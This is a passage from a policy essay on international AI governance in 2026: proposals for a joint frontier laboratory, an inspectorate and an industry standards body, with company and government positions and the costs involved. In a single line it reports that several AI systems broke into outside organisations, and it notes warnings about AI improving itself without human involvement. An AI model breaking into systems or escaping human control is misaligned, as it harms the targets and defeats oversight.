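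Withholding supplies would do the most damage of the peaceful options. The proposed founders could hold back Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips, German optics and Japanese materials, though not most finished AI chips, which are made in Taiwan. The pressure would build slowly, because existing factories and data centres would keep working, while the United States could retaliate quickly. The Dutch company ASML uses light sources made in San Diego in its most advanced lithography machines, and all four countries rely on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China at American urging, so a threat to lift those restrictions would be hard to believe.

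The other peaceful threats look weaker. Germany and the Netherlands could not close the European market by themselves, because the EU runs trade policy for its members. A ban on working for American projects would have little effect on scientists who had already settled in the United States. The new European laboratory has far too little money to threaten American companies. Military threats are also hard to believe, because an ally is very unlikely to attack the United States and a hostile power that did so would risk nuclear war. They might become believable only if a government thought a rival's AI was about to end its country's independence.

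Forethought replies that the suppliers' threats need not be very credible, because the United States would keep most of the control and so concede little. Suppose sharing control would cost the United States $50 billion, and losing its suppliers would cost $1 trillion. Sharing control would then be worthwhile if the chance that the suppliers would carry out their threats were more than 5%. If sharing control cost $500 billion, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

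The Intelsat for AGI proposal would require little from the American government but a lot from American companies, which would lose the right to train frontier models outside the project without approval. Allies would have the best chance if they formed a coalition before opening talks with Washington, as Forethought advises, since the United States could otherwise make a separate deal with each supplier.

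### What the companies say they want

OpenAI has supported an international inspection body since May 2023. In June 2026, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief researcher, called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

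On 19 October, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had described three possible outcomes at a staff meeting the week before. In the first, a body like the IAEA would audit the most powerful systems before release and track the world's use of computing power. In the second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories would merge or work under one organisation that supplied models to participating countries. In the third, one developer would use self-improving AI to gain so much economic power that it could cut its rivals off from chips.

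Altman seemed to favour the inspectorate and called the third outcome "terrible", according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*. He named that outcome the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky. The label is odd because Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, an institute that wants to halt such development. Inc. Russia reports that Altman also complained that there were few workable proposals for limiting the speed of AI development, and said OpenAI must not lose ground to its rivals. All these accounts rely on unnamed people who knew about the meeting.

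On 30 November OpenAI published its own position, defending a competitive industry on the grounds that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Under its proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Unlike a compute limit, such a threshold would not weaken as algorithms improved, but a developer could not be sure of a model's score before starting to train it.

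This is compatible with an inspectorate but not with a merger of the main laboratories. OpenAI nevertheless supplies some evidence that competition discourages caution. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind.

OpenAI may still change its mind. According to Infobae, it plans to decide within a year which of the three outcomes to promote. A merger may become harder in the meantime, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public. New shareholders would be buying a share of future profits that an exclusive project would eliminate or greatly reduce.

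Hassabis has come closer than the other leading executives to supporting the full proposal. In February 2025 he said he would like a research collaboration on AGI modelled on CERN, with a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. His July 2026 proposal was much more modest. He called for a standards body backed by the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers.

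Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on 12 September that the industry should slow down, and Hassabis agreed the same day. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. In a second essay, in November, Amodei set out principles for legislation that included audits and ways to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. These measures would limit companies while leaving them separate.

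Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects even industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat reports that Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. With Meta opposed to coordination, governments could not build an exclusive project from volunteers alone.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

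李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for an AI safety authority. The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting accidents and security failures. It would also accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The founders had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre. They did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models.

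The authority would be closer to an inspectorate than to a reduced version of the "Demis plan", as Infobae describes it, because it would not build AI or merge laboratories. It would also be weaker than FINRA, the body it is modeled on. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which a government agency supervises, whereas an AI company could apparently ignore the new authority without breaking any law.

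The plan's origin is discouraging for anyone who wants an exclusive project. According to 李, the White House had considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. If opposition from two executives could help stop a domestic regulator, a ban on their most valuable work would meet far more resistance.

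### What governments have asked for

In September, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Kenya and South Africa were among the countries that joined the European Commission in a statement calling for mandatory testing of AI, independent evaluation and common reporting of serious incidents. The United States, Britain and China did not sign, according to Fakty's *Контроль над ИИ* (2026). Press counts of the signatories range from 20 to 22.

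President Alexander Stubb of Finland, one of the statement's organisers, said he would prefer any oversight body to be something like the IAEA within the United Nations. He left the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown. Germany supported the statement, but France, Italy and Poland were not among its supporters, although all three have since helped to launch the European frontier laboratory.

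The United States and China have made some progress with each other. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models and warn each other directly of serious incidents (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*).

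Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither agreement limits AI training or gives inspectors access to data centres.

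On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An American-led monopoly might suit Trump better than global regulation, since the United States would hold most of the votes. But he would still have to restrain American companies, and Infobae reports that his administration's new Super Intelligence Force has ruled out proposing legislation.

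In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. As China described it then, the organisation would coordinate AI rules and help developing countries gain access to the technology. It would not require China to open its frontier laboratories to foreign partners or stop their work. China's support for cooperation is therefore weak evidence that it would join MAGIC.

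Britain hopes to bring the two powers into a wider agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" to promote human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. He wants G20 leaders to agree on it at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek the agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

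Chatham House thinks Britain can lead on this but needs both the United States and China to take part. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's analysis, Politico reported American resistance to international regulation in December and expected little visible progress when Britain took over the G20 presidency in Miami that month. An official compared the likely approach to a "coalition of the willing", in which Britain would start with the countries that were ready to act. That could produce common standards, but a ban on frontier training would be nearly useless without the United States and China, which do most of it.

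On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a similar deadline, asking governments to create a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). If all these efforts succeeded, the world might have common tests, an incident register and an inspectorate, but governments would still have to negotiate a shared laboratory and a ban on its rivals from scratch.

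### Cost and time

CERN's members contributed about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.3 billion) in 2022. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, more than 500 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies also use their data centres to serve customers and run ordinary software. But a laboratory with CERN's budget could not keep up with them if their AI development were unrestricted.

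MAGIC's first models would only need to match GPT-4, and CERN's budget of $1.3 billion would pay for about 16 training runs at GPT-4's reported cost. The larger cost would be the business that companies lost under the ban. If the ban made the four companies' planned investment for 2026 worth just a tenth less, they would lose $72.5 billion, more than 50 times CERN's budget. Governments would have to compensate the companies or overcome their political opposition.

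Intelsat for AGI would be expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the countries that received the reserved 10% of the shares paid nothing towards one such run, and everyone else paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe about $578 billion. The eight smaller founders would owe about $21 billion each if they divided their part equally, which is roughly 8% of New Zealand's annual GDP. Investors would owe the remaining $256 billion.

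Forethought doubts that governments could easily invest $1 trillion in one project, let alone $10 trillion, so it would prefer the project to start soon, while training is cheaper. Governments could reduce some costs by ordering chips years ahead, commissioning power stations and relaxing planning rules.

A consortium may find it harder to start in time than to raise money. Building a laboratory as quickly as CERN built its first accelerator would take about four years, so if leaders agreed at the Manchester summit in November 2027 to found one, it would open in late 2031. OpenAI expects AI systems to do a significant part of its research alongside its staff by March 2028. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, AI improving itself without human involvement has come much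 closer in recent months. A project that hired existing companies could start much sooner than a new laboratory.

Restrictions can also start sooner than a joint laboratory, at least when a government already has the legal power to impose them. The American chip rule of 16 November took effect in three days. A worldwide ban on large training runs would need new laws and inspectors, but countries could begin with national limits while they negotiated over a laboratory. They would then have to keep those limits for years before receiving the benefits meant to make the limits acceptable.

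### What could change the calculation

A disaster is the most obvious event that might persuade governments and companies to join. Several AI systems broke into outside organisations in 2026, but governments and companies responded mainly with voluntary commitments, talks and proposals for standards. A much more harmful incident might make stronger limits popular, though its effect would depend on whom people blamed. If an American model harmed both the United States and China, the two countries might see a common danger. But if the US government blamed a Chinese model, it might spend more on American laboratories and tighten its chip controls.

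If there were clear evidence that one company was about to win the AI race, its rivals might prefer a merger to losing their access to chips, and other governments might be willing to pay for a share of control. But the leader would have less reason to agree as its advantage grew. A merger would be easiest to agree on while several parties thought they might lose.

American politics could change too. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, and voters will choose a new president in 2028. A president who supported MAGIC would normally still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty.

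Rising costs might eventually give governments their strongest peaceful means of persuading companies to join. If companies could no longer finance the largest training runs themselves, they would need public money, electricity and guaranteed supplies of chips, and governments could make joint ownership a condition of that help. If private investors kept paying, or cheaper methods made huge runs unnecessary, governments would have to rely on legislation instead.
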